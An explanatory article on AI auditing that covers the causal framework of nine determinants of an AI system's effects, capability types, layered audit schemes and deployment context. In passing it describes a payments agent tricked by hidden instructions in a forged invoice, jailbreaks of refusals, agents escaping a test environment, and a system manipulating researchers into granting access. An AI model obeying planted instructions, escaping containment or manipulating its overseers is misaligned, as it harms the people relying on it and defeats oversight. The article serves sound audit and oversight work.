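# Matching AI audits to the factors that determine an AI system's effects

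## What an AI audit is and why it starts from causes

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, in a way that gives other people grounds to rely on a conclusion about it. Companies, regulators, researchers and journalists all carry out audits. Some auditors query a public chatbot, while others conduct interviews and review documents inside a company. Which kind of audit is worth doing depends on what could go wrong, and many factors besides the model affect that.

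The same language model can pose different risks in different settings. A novelist who uses it to draft scenes reads every line before sending the text to anyone. The likely harms are modest, such as a passage copied from someone else's book, and a test of the model's writing would find most of them. If a company gives the model access to its payment system to settle suppliers' invoices overnight, a forged invoice with hidden instructions could cause the model to send money to a thief before anyone notices. An auditor there would want to know how the model responds to forged invoices, but also how large a payment it can make without approval, who can change the list of suppliers, and whether anyone reads the logs. Testing the model alone would give the same result in both settings and miss the differences in access, use and who bears the loss.

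Each of these is a determinant, meaning a factor that helps to cause an AI system's effects on the world. The system's abilities and tendencies, its training, its security and the way its developer is run are also determinants. Auditors who start from causes first identify which determinants could produce the effect in question, then choose examinations that can establish something about them. The most explicit scheme of this kind is the causal framework published in 2023 by Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models.

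### The vocabulary

The model is the trained network. The system is the model together with whatever shapes its behaviour in use, such as a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every user's message) or a retrieval database (documents from which software picks relevant passages to add to the model's input). Either can change what the system can do without changing the model. Putting the company's supplier contracts in a retrieval database lets a model that has never seen them tell an overcharge from an agreed price rise. A system prompt that sets out the bank's message format lets the model compose a payment order that the bank will accept. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole from a part examined in isolation.

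Published definitions of an audit differ mainly in how strict they are. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, require an assessor separate from the engineering team, a named target, stated expectations and the aim of holding someone to account. This excludes papers that study fairness in the abstract. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe an audit as typically measuring compliance with pre-existing standards. The broader definition at the start of this section also includes tests whose results cannot yet be judged against an agreed standard. Such standards are usually missing for the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues observe that organisations differ substantially on what makes a capability dangerous and how much risk is acceptable.

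An evaluation, in their usage, measures or characterises a property of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. People in the field usually use "evals" more narrowly to mean AI system evaluations, which test a system's capabilities, internal structure or propensities (its tendencies to show one behaviour rather than another it is also capable of).

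A compliance audit checks a system or an organisation against criteria fixed in advance. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out such an audit and adapts it to New York City's law on hiring software. Because a compliance audit checks only these criteria, a system can pass while causing harm that they don't cover.

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit justifies in its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues grade it in four AI Assurance Levels. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use the word differently in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They borrow it from business accounting to mean a review that runs throughout a system's life, covers both the development process and the outcomes, and aims at improvement. They use "audit" for examining outcomes, mostly after release and with a more punitive purpose. They acknowledge that other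 researchers call both activities auditing, as the broad definition does.

Researchers define "internal" and "external" auditors differently. Verma and colleagues count an organisation's own audit team as internal and outside firms as external. Birhane and colleagues count an outside firm as internal if the developer hires it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator". According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture's staff will have access comparable to an employee's, and Anthropic will fund the work directly. Accenture is therefore external by Verma and colleagues' definition but internal by Birhane and colleagues'. The plainer term "third party" covers any examiner outside the developer, hired or not, without implying that the examiner is independent.

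### From hiring audits to frontier developers

Audits for discrimination are older than AI software. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. Researchers and journalists later tested algorithms for similar bias. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates for the US justice system whether a defendant will reoffend, and reported that it was biased against defendants of colour. Verma and colleagues give this as an early example of an AI audit. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that programs that classify faces by gender were significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring independent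 audits of hiring software, which *Auditing of AI* (2024) rated the most mature government regulation of its kind.

Academic work on AI audits grew substantially. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 audit studies presented at computing conferences between 2018 and 2022 and found that only some led to the accountability their authors wanted.

A few of those studies already dealt with language models such as GPT-3. From 2023, specialised organisations began studying what such models could do with little human help. One of them, METR, was originally the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and announced in September 2023 that it would become independent. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* lists completing long tasks, exploiting security flaws and acquiring resources among the abilities METR tests. Unlike ProPublica's,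 these audits look for harm that may not have happened yet, often in a model that the public cannot use.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed extending the examination from models to the companies that build them. They define "frontier" developers as those whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best. Auditors would use confidential information to check these companies' safety and security claims and to compare their systems and practices with relevant standards. In June, Google called for audits of frontier models under government oversight, as Hashim reported in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. In September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an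 AI model is safe*.

### Why a list of methods does not pick an audit

Birhane and colleagues classify AI audits by who conducts them (academics, journalists, civil society, regulators, consultancies, law firms) and by what they target. They put audits of products, models and algorithms in one group and audits of datasets in another. A third group, "ecosystem" audits, looks at the communities around a system. In one example, researchers held workshops with families and front-line staff affected by child-welfare algorithms. Even the target categories depend heavily on audit method. Birhane and colleagues group products, models and algorithms together because auditors examine them in similar ways, and they separate datasets partly because auditors examine those differently.

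*Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) lists five types of audit identified in earlier work. Governance or compliance audits check whether a system follows government policy, and ethics-based audits check whether it is consistent with ethical principles. Empirical audits use an algorithm's inputs and outputs to infer what it does. Technical audits test whether the system is robust and works as intended. Data audits review how an organisation collects and handles data. The types overlap. Züger and colleagues, for example, class their own interview-based method as an ethics-based audit with empirical and technical elements.

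Testing the payments agent with a batch of forged invoices would be an empirical audit, and also a technical one because it tests robustness. But an auditor can't tell from the list whether that test is enough, or whether the greater danger is an approval limit that the company set too high. Such a limit fits awkwardly under any of the five categories. Neither scheme was meant to settle this question. Birhane and colleagues wanted to describe a field and learn which audits have consequences, and their categories work well enough for that.

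The proposal by Brundage and colleagues comes closer because it starts with risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Yet it prescribes the same two activities for every category, verifying the company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices. It also covers only developers, so it excludes a firm that merely connects someone else's model to its bank account. Brundage and colleagues say that high-risk settings need their own assessments.

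There is experimental evidence, too, that the question should come before the method. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to stand in for auditors. They varied how far each stand-in could see into the model under audit, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The results differed by task:

- Estimating how far apart a classifier's average predictions lay for two groups of people depended more on queries and size than on deeper access.
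- Detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another depended decisively on access to internal layers.
- Detecting lies by four large language models required a first step into the internal layers, after which more queries and a larger stand-in helped modestly.

The first two experiments used small classifiers, with synthetic data for the fairness task, and a better-designed stand-in might achieve more with the same resources, so the exact quantities will not carry over to a commercial system. The contrast between tasks is still useful, because an auditor who can only send queries may be able to measure a fairness gap well but struggle to catch a doctored answer. The quality of a query-only audit therefore depends on which risk it examines.

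### What third parties examine in practice

Brundage and colleagues surveyed third-party work on frontier AI as of December 2025. That work concentrated on capabilities and, increasingly, on propensities such as deception. Its main subjects were biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. Most evaluators had only "black-box" access, so they could send queries and read the replies but could not see the model's internal workings. They rarely had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. Some developers changed a model during the test, which invalidated earlier results.

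Safeguards received less attention. Specialist firms tried to break the protections of individual systems, but few outsiders checked whether a company would notice a harmful project split into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. Organisations received even less attention, and the exceptions the survey lists are recent and partial, such as METR's review of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. The survey found no explicit third-party assessment of any frontier company's safety culture. Outsiders also did little verification in the strict sense, partly because companies' claims about their safeguards were too vague to confirm or refute.

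Where nothing had been published, the authors relied on their own experience. Several of them work for organisations that conduct evaluations and stand to gain from more such work, but they are also the people most likely to know what happens under confidential contracts. By their account, a company with a payments agent may learn something from outside testing about the model's hacking skill or readiness to deceive, but little about the developer's safeguards and nothing about the company's own approval limits.

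Evaluators who spoke to NPR in September 2026 described much the same situation, although three of them, Patricia Paskov, Conrad Stosz and Anka Reuel, also co-wrote the earlier survey. The strongest new evidence comes from a written disclosure. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI to examine the Astra model for five business days before release and narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got only four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

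More time would not remove every difficulty. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, said that results are hard to extend beyond the settings of the test. He nonetheless saw fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Reuel warned that results have more sources of variation each time the subject widens, from a model to a system to several interacting agents. This complicates audits of whole systems, because the examination closest to real use may also be the hardest to repeat.

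Outside evaluators have gained deeper access in some cases since the 2025 survey. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Embedded evaluators at Anthropic would have broader access. They are to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. This would extend outside scrutiny to training and company decisions, where the survey found very little. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic considers the standards for such evaluators' access, reporting and funding unsettled.

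## Tracing an AI system's effects back to their causes

In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues advise auditors to start from an AI system's effects and work backwards to their causes. They had catastrophes in mind, but a fraudulent payment is easier to trace. Suppose the company that lets a language model settle its suppliers' invoices loses £40,000 to a forged invoice.

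The step just before the effect is a behaviour, meaning what the system did and the context in which it did it. Here the agent sent a payment order after reading a forged invoice. The behaviour depends on nine determinants. Auditors will mostly use the chain before any harm has occurred, by imagining an effect and working out what would have to be in place for it to happen.

### The nine determinants

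The agent could send the order because it was connected to the payment system. That connection is an affordance, a resource or opportunity in the environment that lets a system affect the world. A system's affordances depend on how widely its developer distributes it, which interfaces and programs receive its outputs, and whether it trains on live interactions. They also depend on guardrails, such as a rule that a person must approve any payment above £500. Affordances directly affect a system's behaviour because they determine which of its abilities it can currently use.

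The agent also had to be able to compose a valid order and be inclined to obey instructions hidden in a document. Sharkey and colleagues group these two factors together, calling the first absolute capabilities (everything a system could do given any possible set of affordances) and the second propensities. They illustrate the difference with GPT-3.5, which had a propensity to refuse requests for harmful content but was still capable of producing it, as users showed by finding wording that got round the refusals.

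Capabilities and propensities arise from the system's mechanistic structure, which consists of the algorithms that the network implements, given its architecture, trained parameters and inputs such as the system prompt. This structure is listed as a separate factor because behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent. If an auditor could inspect the structure and establish that a system had no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, they could predict that it would be unable to explain how to make a bioweapon. In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues considered the available methods too immature for such predictions.

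Learning produces the structure. It includes the long first phase of training on a large body of text, later fine-tuning on smaller sets, and in-context learning, in which a system picks up a task from examples or instructions in its prompt without any change to its parameters. The length of a training phase is a poor guide to its importance. For example, one fine-tuning method greatly improved a language model's performance with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the computation used in its original training.

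What a system learns depends in turn on effective compute and the content of its training data. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its use, so a better algorithm raises it even if the developer buys no new chips. Removing text on a dangerous subject from the training data makes the corresponding skill harder to acquire, but a system may still work out, for example, how to synthesise a dangerous chemical from what it knows about similar, safe ones.

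The remaining determinants are arrangements that people make:

- **Security** covers protection against theft of the system, against misuse through hidden instructions or evasive prompts, and against a system that acts on its own, along with plans for responding to incidents. It acts mainly on affordances, since a thief can connect a stolen model to anything.
- **Deployment design** settles who gets access to the system, when, and to which functions. It also acts on affordances.
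- **Training-experiment design** settles how the developer will train the system, including the data, architecture, algorithms, safety checks and any affordances the system has during training.
- **Governance and institutions** are the rules, norms and incentives under which people decide about training, deployment and security.

The chain that Sharkey and colleagues describe has two branches. In the first, training design determines the compute, data and learning process, which give the system its structure and therefore its capabilities and propensities. In the second, deployment design and security determine most of its affordances. Both branches lead to the system's behaviour, and governance acts on both. For the forged invoice, an auditor following the first branch would ask why the model obeys text inside documents, and one following the second would ask who let it pay £40,000 unsupervised.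 A fix on either branch might have prevented the loss.

### Which audit covers which determinant

Each of the framework's five types of audit targets particular determinants. AI system evaluations test the system itself. Security audits review protections against theft, misuse and unintended access, while deployment audits review plans for giving people and systems access. Training design audits review how a developer intends to train a system, and governance audits review the organisations involved. The table draws on both the paper and a companion post, Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, which describes what each type examines.

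| Determinant | System evaluation | Security audit | Deployment audit | Training design audit | Governance audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordances (shared) | | Access gained unintentionally | Access granted on purpose | Access during training | |
| Absolute capabilities and propensities | Yes | | | | |
| Mechanistic structure | Yes | | | | |
| Learning | Yes | | | | |
| Effective compute and training data | | | | Yes | |
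| Security (shared) | | Yes | Customer checks and monitoring | | Protection of whistleblowers |
| Deployment design (shared) | | | Yes | If training continues after release | |
| Training-experiment design | | | | Yes | |
| Governance and institutions | | | | | Yes |

Three audits cover affordances because a system can gain the same affordance in three ways. For example, a developer may offer internet access as a product feature, an engineer may leave a firewall open, or a training run may use live web pages. With three auditors involved, each may assume that another has checked the connection. Sharkey and colleagues would reduce this risk by auditing every proposed change in affordances, whatever its origin.

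They also prefer affordances to the older division between training and deployment. A chatbot that learns from conversations with the public is still in training, yet it can already harm someone. Risk depends on whom and what the system can reach, which the phase indicates only roughly.

### Three kinds of capability

Affordances and capabilities together determine what a system can do, and Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three senses of "can". Suppose an office assistant has a chat window and a web browser, and could do ten tasks if it had every tool those tasks require. Those ten tasks are its absolute capabilities.

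With its present tools, the system can do four of the ten tasks: summarise a report, draft a letter, translate a page and look up a train time. These are its contextual capabilities. It can do three more by using the browser to get what it lacks. It can add long numbers correctly with an online calculator, run a short program on a website that offers the service, and send email after opening a free account. It therefore has seven reachable capabilities. It cannot pay an invoice, edit staff records or move stock with a warehouse robot, because these tasks need connections it has no way of getting.

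The contextual capabilities (C) are a subset of the reachable capabilities (R), which are a subset of the absolute capabilities (A). Here the three sets contain 4, 7 and 10 capabilities. The next table shows how different changes, each made separately from this starting point, affect these sizes.

| Change | Contextual | Reachable | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| The company connects the payment system | 5 | 8 | 10 |
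| The company adds a tool for running programs | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| The company takes the assistant offline and stores it | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Training teaches it to fly a drone that it cannot reach | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Training teaches it to fill in a tax form in the chat window | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Training teaches it to talk a clerk into handing over the login for staff records | 5 | 9 | 11 |

Adding a tool raises the contextual number but not the absolute one. It also raises the reachable number, unless the assistant could already have obtained an equivalent tool. Further training that teaches a new task raises the absolute number, but it raises the other two only if the assistant has, or can get, the tools for that task. A system can therefore grow much more capable during training on a fixed body of text while posing little immediate danger, because its outputs at that stage are predictions about the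 text and aren't sent anywhere else.

In the last row, one new skill adds two reachable tasks: the persuasion itself and the editing of staff records that it makes possible. Sharkey and colleagues worry about a more extreme version, in which a system whose only outside contact is a terminal manipulates the researchers using it into granting internet access. In 2026, OpenAI's agents did reach further than their testers intended when they escaped from a testing environment, though they used technical means rather than persuasion. An auditor who had listed only the tools those agents were supposed to have would have understated what they could do.

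The numbers depend on choices that the definitions leave open. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but succeed after browsing to an online calculator. They call this a reachable capability, but the browser is already one of the system's affordances, so someone else could reasonably call it contextual. The number of absolute capabilities is even harder to determine. Taken literally, "any hypothetical set of available affordances" includes access to a better AI system that does the work on request, so almost any task would count.

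*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) defines a capability more practically, as what a system can do under ideal conditions, with good prompting and sufficient resources. The auditor still has to decide what "sufficient" means by choosing a list of tools and tasks before counting anything.

Finding the reachable number also requires a map of which abilities lead to which others, and a simple map can miss abilities that depend on a combination. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) examines graphs in which an arrow from u to v means that having u alone is enough to obtain v. Such a graph cannot show that v requires both u₁ and u₂ unless its maker adds artificial points for the combination. Suppose that renting a server takes an email address and a means of payment. An auditor who checks what each one unlocks separately will not discover that an assistant with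 both could rent a server. The figure of 8 in the payment row is based on the assumption that no such combination exists. Checking every pair of tools is feasible for a small office assistant, but the number of combinations grows quickly as a company adds tools.

### Where the framework is weak

Sharkey and colleagues describe their causal graph in words. They attach no probabilities to its links and don't report how much a change in one determinant alters another. An auditor can use the graph to notice that nobody has examined security, but not to decide whether a month spent on security would prevent more fraudulent payments than a month spent testing the model. The paper is a January 2024 preprint that has not undergone peer review, and no later version has replaced it.

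Narrower questions allow a more explicit approach. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes audits that look for unfairness along particular causal pathways. The audits start from a stated graph of assumed causes, and the paper reports how closely raters agreed on that graph (0.81 and 0.74, where 1 is complete agreement). It also tests how much an unmeasured factor could distort the results. The paper relies on synthetic data and lists the correctness of the graph among its limitations, since raters can agree on a graph that is wrong.

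The comparison is a little unfair to Sharkey and colleagues. An auditor can count the many decisions made about individual people, but there is no such record of catastrophes caused by advanced AI from which to make estimates. A verbal graph may be the best available for that subject, as long as readers don't assume that the nine determinants contribute equally to the risk.

The backward chain also omits the ways a system's behaviour can change the factors that shape it. An assistant that persuades a clerk to hand over a login changes its own affordances, and a chatbot that trains on its conversations changes its own capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues discuss both possibilities, but an auditor who works down the list once, from behaviour to governance, could miss them.

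It is also difficult to separate a system from its surroundings. Scaffolding is software that passes a model's outputs to other models, or back to the same one, so that they can work through a long task. In the framework, scaffolding programs influence affordances, while the prompts inside them shape capabilities. Developers usually write both at once when they build an agent, and a single edit may add a tool to the program and instructions for using it to the prompt. Strictly, that edit changes two determinants and calls for two kinds of audit.

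The same problem arises with documents. If the company puts its supplier contracts in a retrieval database, under the framework they count as part of the system, and the change calls for a new evaluation. If it puts the same contracts on an internal website that the agent can browse, they count as part of the environment, and a deployment audit covers the change. The agent may be able to do exactly the same things in both cases.

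*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, lists both tool use and connections to outside software among an agent's capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues would also call skill in choosing a tool a capability, but they would call the connection an affordance. Using a single category spares a company some hard classification. Separate categories help more when something has gone wrong, because a company can cut a connection in minutes, while changing what a model has learned takes further training.

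Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capabilities and affordances "orthogonal", meaning that either can change while the other stays fixed, as in the table above. They also expect the two to rise together at high levels of capability, because powerful systems attract thieves and may become able to copy themselves out of a developer's computers. A company can in principle keep a powerful model's affordances low, but in practice its restrictions are more likely to fail than they would be with a weaker model. An auditor who rates capabilities as high and affordances as low, and concludes that the overall risk is moderate, is therefore assuming that affordances will stay low.

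A deeper objection is that capabilities and affordances cannot be independent under the older meaning of "affordance" in psychology and philosophy. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) builds on Anthony Chemero's view that an affordance is a relation between an organism's abilities and features of its environment. The paper writes this relation as φ(a, o, e), meaning that an object o affords some action to an actor a in an environment e. In this sense, a payment form affords paying only to an agent that can fill it in, so training an agent to do so creates a new affordance even though nobody has added a tool. Sharkey and colleagues' definition of affordances, "resources and opportunities", mixes the two meanings. An auditor can avoid the problem by listing only tools, connections and access as affordances, and treating what the system can do with them as contextual capabilities.

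Sharkey and colleagues deliberately exclude bias and fairness from their framework, as well as systems with narrow applications, such as autonomous weapons. They also give cost, political feasibility and current technical limits less weight than safety. Much of their causal chain would still apply to hiring software. A wrongful rejection is an effect, the low score that led to it is the system's behaviour, and the training data helps to explain the score. But they check training data for dangerous or sensitive content, whereas an auditor of hiring software would check whether the data represents applicants fairly. None of the nine determinants covers who applies for the job or whether a recruiter reads the rejected applications.

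### A scheme with three layers

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) addresses those everyday harms and divides audits into three layers. Governance audits examine the companies that develop language models. Model audits examine a model after its initial training, before anyone adapts or releases it. Application audits examine the products built on the model, and include functionality and impact audits. A functionality audit checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and ethical, and whether it fits the uses that the model's developer intended. An impact audit examines how the outputs affect different groups of people and the environment, regardless of the product's purpose.

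Each layer supplies evidence to the others. If a model audit finds that a model often misreads figures in scanned documents, the auditor of the payments product checks whether the company has accounted for these errors. The developer then receives logs from the product and uses them to improve the model and correct its published description. A governance audit checks that the developer has a procedure for receiving such feedback. Apollo Research describes one comparable link, from system evaluations to deployment audits, but Mökander and colleagues make the exchange central to their scheme and argue that no layer gives meaningful assurance without it.

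They do not use the list of nine determinants, so the right-hand column below places each one where they describe the nearest equivalent check.

| Determinant | Causal framework | Three-layer scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Affordances | Deployment, security and training design audits | Governance (rules on access); application (the finished product) |
| Absolute capabilities and propensities | System evaluation | Model; application where harm depends on the setting |
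| Mechanistic structure | System evaluation | Model |
| Learning | System evaluation | Governance (records of training); model; application (monitoring after release) |
| Effective compute and training data | Training design audit | Governance and model |
| Security | Mainly security audit | Governance (rules on access); model (leaks of training data, resistance to attack) |
| Deployment design | Mainly deployment audit | Governance (intended uses and licences); application |
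| Training-experiment design | Training design audit | Governance |
| Governance and institutions | Governance audit | Governance |

Training data appears in two layers because a company's procedures for collecting it are a matter of governance, while the data's gaps and biases show up in the model. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and say that one could draw the boundaries differently. Their scheme differs most from the causal framework on security. In a model audit, "information security" means how hard it is to extract training data from the model. The scheme has no separate audit for the theft of the model itself, one of the main dangers in the causal framework.

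Affordances have no separate category in the three-layer scheme either. The causal framework treats the payments agent's approval limit as a guardrail and assigns it to a deployment audit. Under the three layers, an application audit would cover the limit only if the auditor thought to ask about it. The company that set the limit would not receive a governance audit, since Mökander and colleagues apply those to model developers. They considered extending governance audits to firms that build on the models, but judged it impractical because there are so many of these firms and they are small and scattered.

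The scheme does better on harms that depend on the setting. Mökander and colleagues assign types of risk to layers of auditing. Governance audits apply most directly to malicious use and leaks of private information, model audits to leaks and false information, and application audits to discrimination and harm from people trusting chatbots too much. They put discrimination in the application layer because what counts as unjust varies between legal systems and uses. But they would make only governance and model audits compulsory for every developer of language models, and would use application audits selectively. A hiring product could therefore go without the audit best suited to its main risk, unless the law or the company requires one.

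### Later extensions

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, also from Apollo Research, is the fullest extension of the causal framework. Its first author, Charlotte Stix, co-wrote the original, so it does not count as independent support. It deals with one risk, that humans lose the ability to direct or stop an AI system. It keeps the original definition of affordances, but Stix and colleagues argue that decision-makers cannot yet base safeguards against this risk on capabilities and propensities.

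Experts do not agree on which AI capabilities matter. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, lists persuasion and offensive hacking in its account of losing control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists some of the same abilities, but also behaviours such as seeking power. Researchers also disagree about which smaller skills make up a dangerous ability, and at what level each becomes a threat. Even agreed thresholds for single capabilities would miss a danger that arises when a system combines several capabilities of moderate strength.

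Stix and colleagues therefore concentrate on three factors outside the system. They keep affordances and add deployment context, which covers the system's use and environment, and permissions, the authorisations that determine how a system may use its affordances. For the payments agent, the connection to the bank is an affordance and the authority to pay up to £500 is a permission. Sharkey and colleagues would have put both under affordances. Separating them makes it clearer that the company can lower the limit without cutting the connection.

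A company can apply this advice today, without waiting for researchers to settle what makes an AI system dangerous. But following it closely requires taking the system's capabilities into account. Stix and colleagues tell decision-makers to consider every action that an affordance could enable, which depends on what the system can do with it. They also ask decision-makers to allow for future systems that manipulate people into granting more access, a concern that matters more the more persuasive a system is. They present their approach as a complement to testing, which is easier to defend than presenting it as a replacement.

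The same categories now appear in regulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU code expects providers to examine their models' propensities and affordances as well as their capabilities when they look for sources of risk. Apollo Research has turned to the training part of the chain, and in July 2026 it called for outside assessments of training runs to become a standard part of safety work on the most advanced models.

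## Describing the setting and the people affected

The nine determinants of the causal framework largely leave out two factors that shape the harm from a mistake. The deployment context is how and where a system is used. The affected population is everyone the system's outputs affect, including people who never use it. An auditor who ignores both can measure a model's error rate precisely without knowing how many people its errors will reach or how much harm each error will do.

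Suppose a government department receives 40,000 claims for disability benefit a year. An AI system reads each application and the attached medical records, then recommends approval or refusal. An officer makes the decision.

### What to record

| What to record | The disability benefit system |
|---|---|
| Use | Recommends approval or refusal of each claim |
| Sector | Public social assistance |
| Users | Benefits officers |
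| People affected who are not users | Claimants, their children and their carers |
| Scale | 40,000 claims a year, every one of which passes through the system |
| Reversibility | Claimants can appeal, but some will fall behind on rent while they wait |
| Vulnerability | Many claimants are ill and have few savings |
| Systems that depend on the output | Payment software, and a housing agency that gives priority to people on the benefit |

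The claimants don't use the system, so a user satisfaction survey would reach only the officers. The last row is easy to miss because the housing agency is a separate organisation. Its staff may not know that an AI system influenced the benefit decision they rely on.

Under "use", an auditor should record how staff actually work with a tool as well as what it produces. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a tool that summarises the medical and service records in a disability claim, with links to the original documents. According to the department, the tool does not determine eligibility, and staff always review the information and make the final decision. This is a narrower use than recommending a refusal, but an officer short of time might read the summary and never open a record that it omits.

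The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a standard format for such descriptions in 2022. Its Framework for the Classification of AI Systems has five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. The first covers users, other affected people and their ability to opt out, and the second includes sector and breadth of deployment. Shared headings make systems easier to compare, though a classification alone does not show which system is more dangerous.

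Technical labels in such a format can also confuse the people who fill it in. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) refers officials to the OECD framework when they classify a model as "discriminative" or "generative". Statisticians call naive Bayes, an old method for sorting items into categories, generative because it models how the data in each category arise. An official who knows the word only from "generative AI" could easily misclassify it.

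### When a setting is high-stakes

Stix and colleagues combine use and environment in one definition because neither is enough alone. The military might use one AI system to transliterate archived documents and another to select targets. The environment is the same, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes setting.

They suggest two characteristics of such settings. People can reasonably expect a malfunction there to cause severe harm, and features such as complexity or a short time to respond make one failure more likely to set off others. A malfunction need not be more likely there than elsewhere.

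Their initial list of high-stakes environments contains critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. Infrastructure and the military each appeared in two of the concrete loss-of-control scenarios they reviewed. They added AI research because companies want to automate it and some researchers fear that doing so could speed up AI progress dangerously. Four scenarios are a thin basis for a list, although governments already treat infrastructure and the military as critical or inherently risky.

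Stix and colleagues want decision-makers to check in every setting, high-stakes or not, whether a failure could spread through connected systems, including those without AI. They recommend threat modelling (working out in advance how harm could occur) and red teaming (having testers try to make the system fail). They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits and safeguards.

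The disability benefit system has only one of the two characteristics. A wrongful refusal can cause severe harm, but an officer sees each recommendation and the department has weeks to correct a mistake. The system would probably not count as high-stakes, even though it could contribute to thousands of wrongful refusals. That is reasonable for a test about losing control of AI, but an auditor concerned with everyday harm can't treat "not high-stakes" as "low risk". The system could also become high-stakes without any change to the model. If the department let it stop existing payments overnight, thousands of people could lose their income before an officer noticed.

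### Why the mix of people matters

An overall error rate depends on who is in the test. Suppose the system makes errors on 2 per cent of claims with typed medical records and 10 per cent of claims with handwritten ones. The supplier tested it mainly on claims from city hospitals, where 90 per cent of records are typed. The department also serves many rural clinics, and half of its claims have handwritten records.

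| 10,000 claims | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sample, 90% A and 10% B | 180 | 100 | 2.8% |
| Deployed population, 50% A and 50% B | 100 | 500 | 6% |

If p is the share of claims in group A, the overall error rate is p × 2% + (1 − p) × 10%. The system is the same in both rows, but the department gets more than twice as many errors as expected from the test, and five out of six of them are on claims from group B.

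An auditor who has the two group rates can recalculate the overall rate for any mix, which isn't possible with only the supplier's single figure of 2.8 per cent. The recalculation assumes that each group's rate stays the same in the new setting, which may be wrong if rural doctors use different forms as well as handwriting.

A group's error rate is also hard to estimate precisely when the test sample contains few of its claims. A sample of 1,000 claims with the supplier's mix contains only 100 from group B. If the system gets ten of those wrong, the 95 per cent confidence interval for group B's error rate runs from about 5.5 to 17.4 per cent. Even if group A's rate is exactly 2 per cent, the department's overall rate could then plausibly be anywhere from just under 4 to nearly 10 per cent. Testing more claims from group B would narrow that range far more than testing the same number from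 group A.

The auditor should also distinguish wrongful refusals from wrongful approvals. A person the department wrongly refuses may lose their home, while a person it wrongly approves may have to repay money they have already spent. Two systems with the same 6 per cent error rate can therefore do very different amounts of harm if one mostly refuses valid claims and the other mostly approves invalid ones.

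### Testing the purpose and the impact

Application audits in the three-layer scheme cover an application's purpose (functionality audits) and its effects on different groups (impact audits). *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) extends the scheme from language models to generative AI in general. It recommends that application audits be continuous and follow an application's impact over time.

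For the disability benefit system, a functionality audit would compare the recommendations with the legal conditions for the benefit. An impact audit would look at who gets refused and what happens to them afterwards. The results can differ if, for example, the law requires two years of unbroken medical records. A system that applies this rule perfectly would pass the functionality audit but recommend refusing many people who are ill and have no regular doctor. The impact audit would reveal this problem, and the department would have to fix it by changing the evidence rules, because a more accurate model would recommend refusing the same people.

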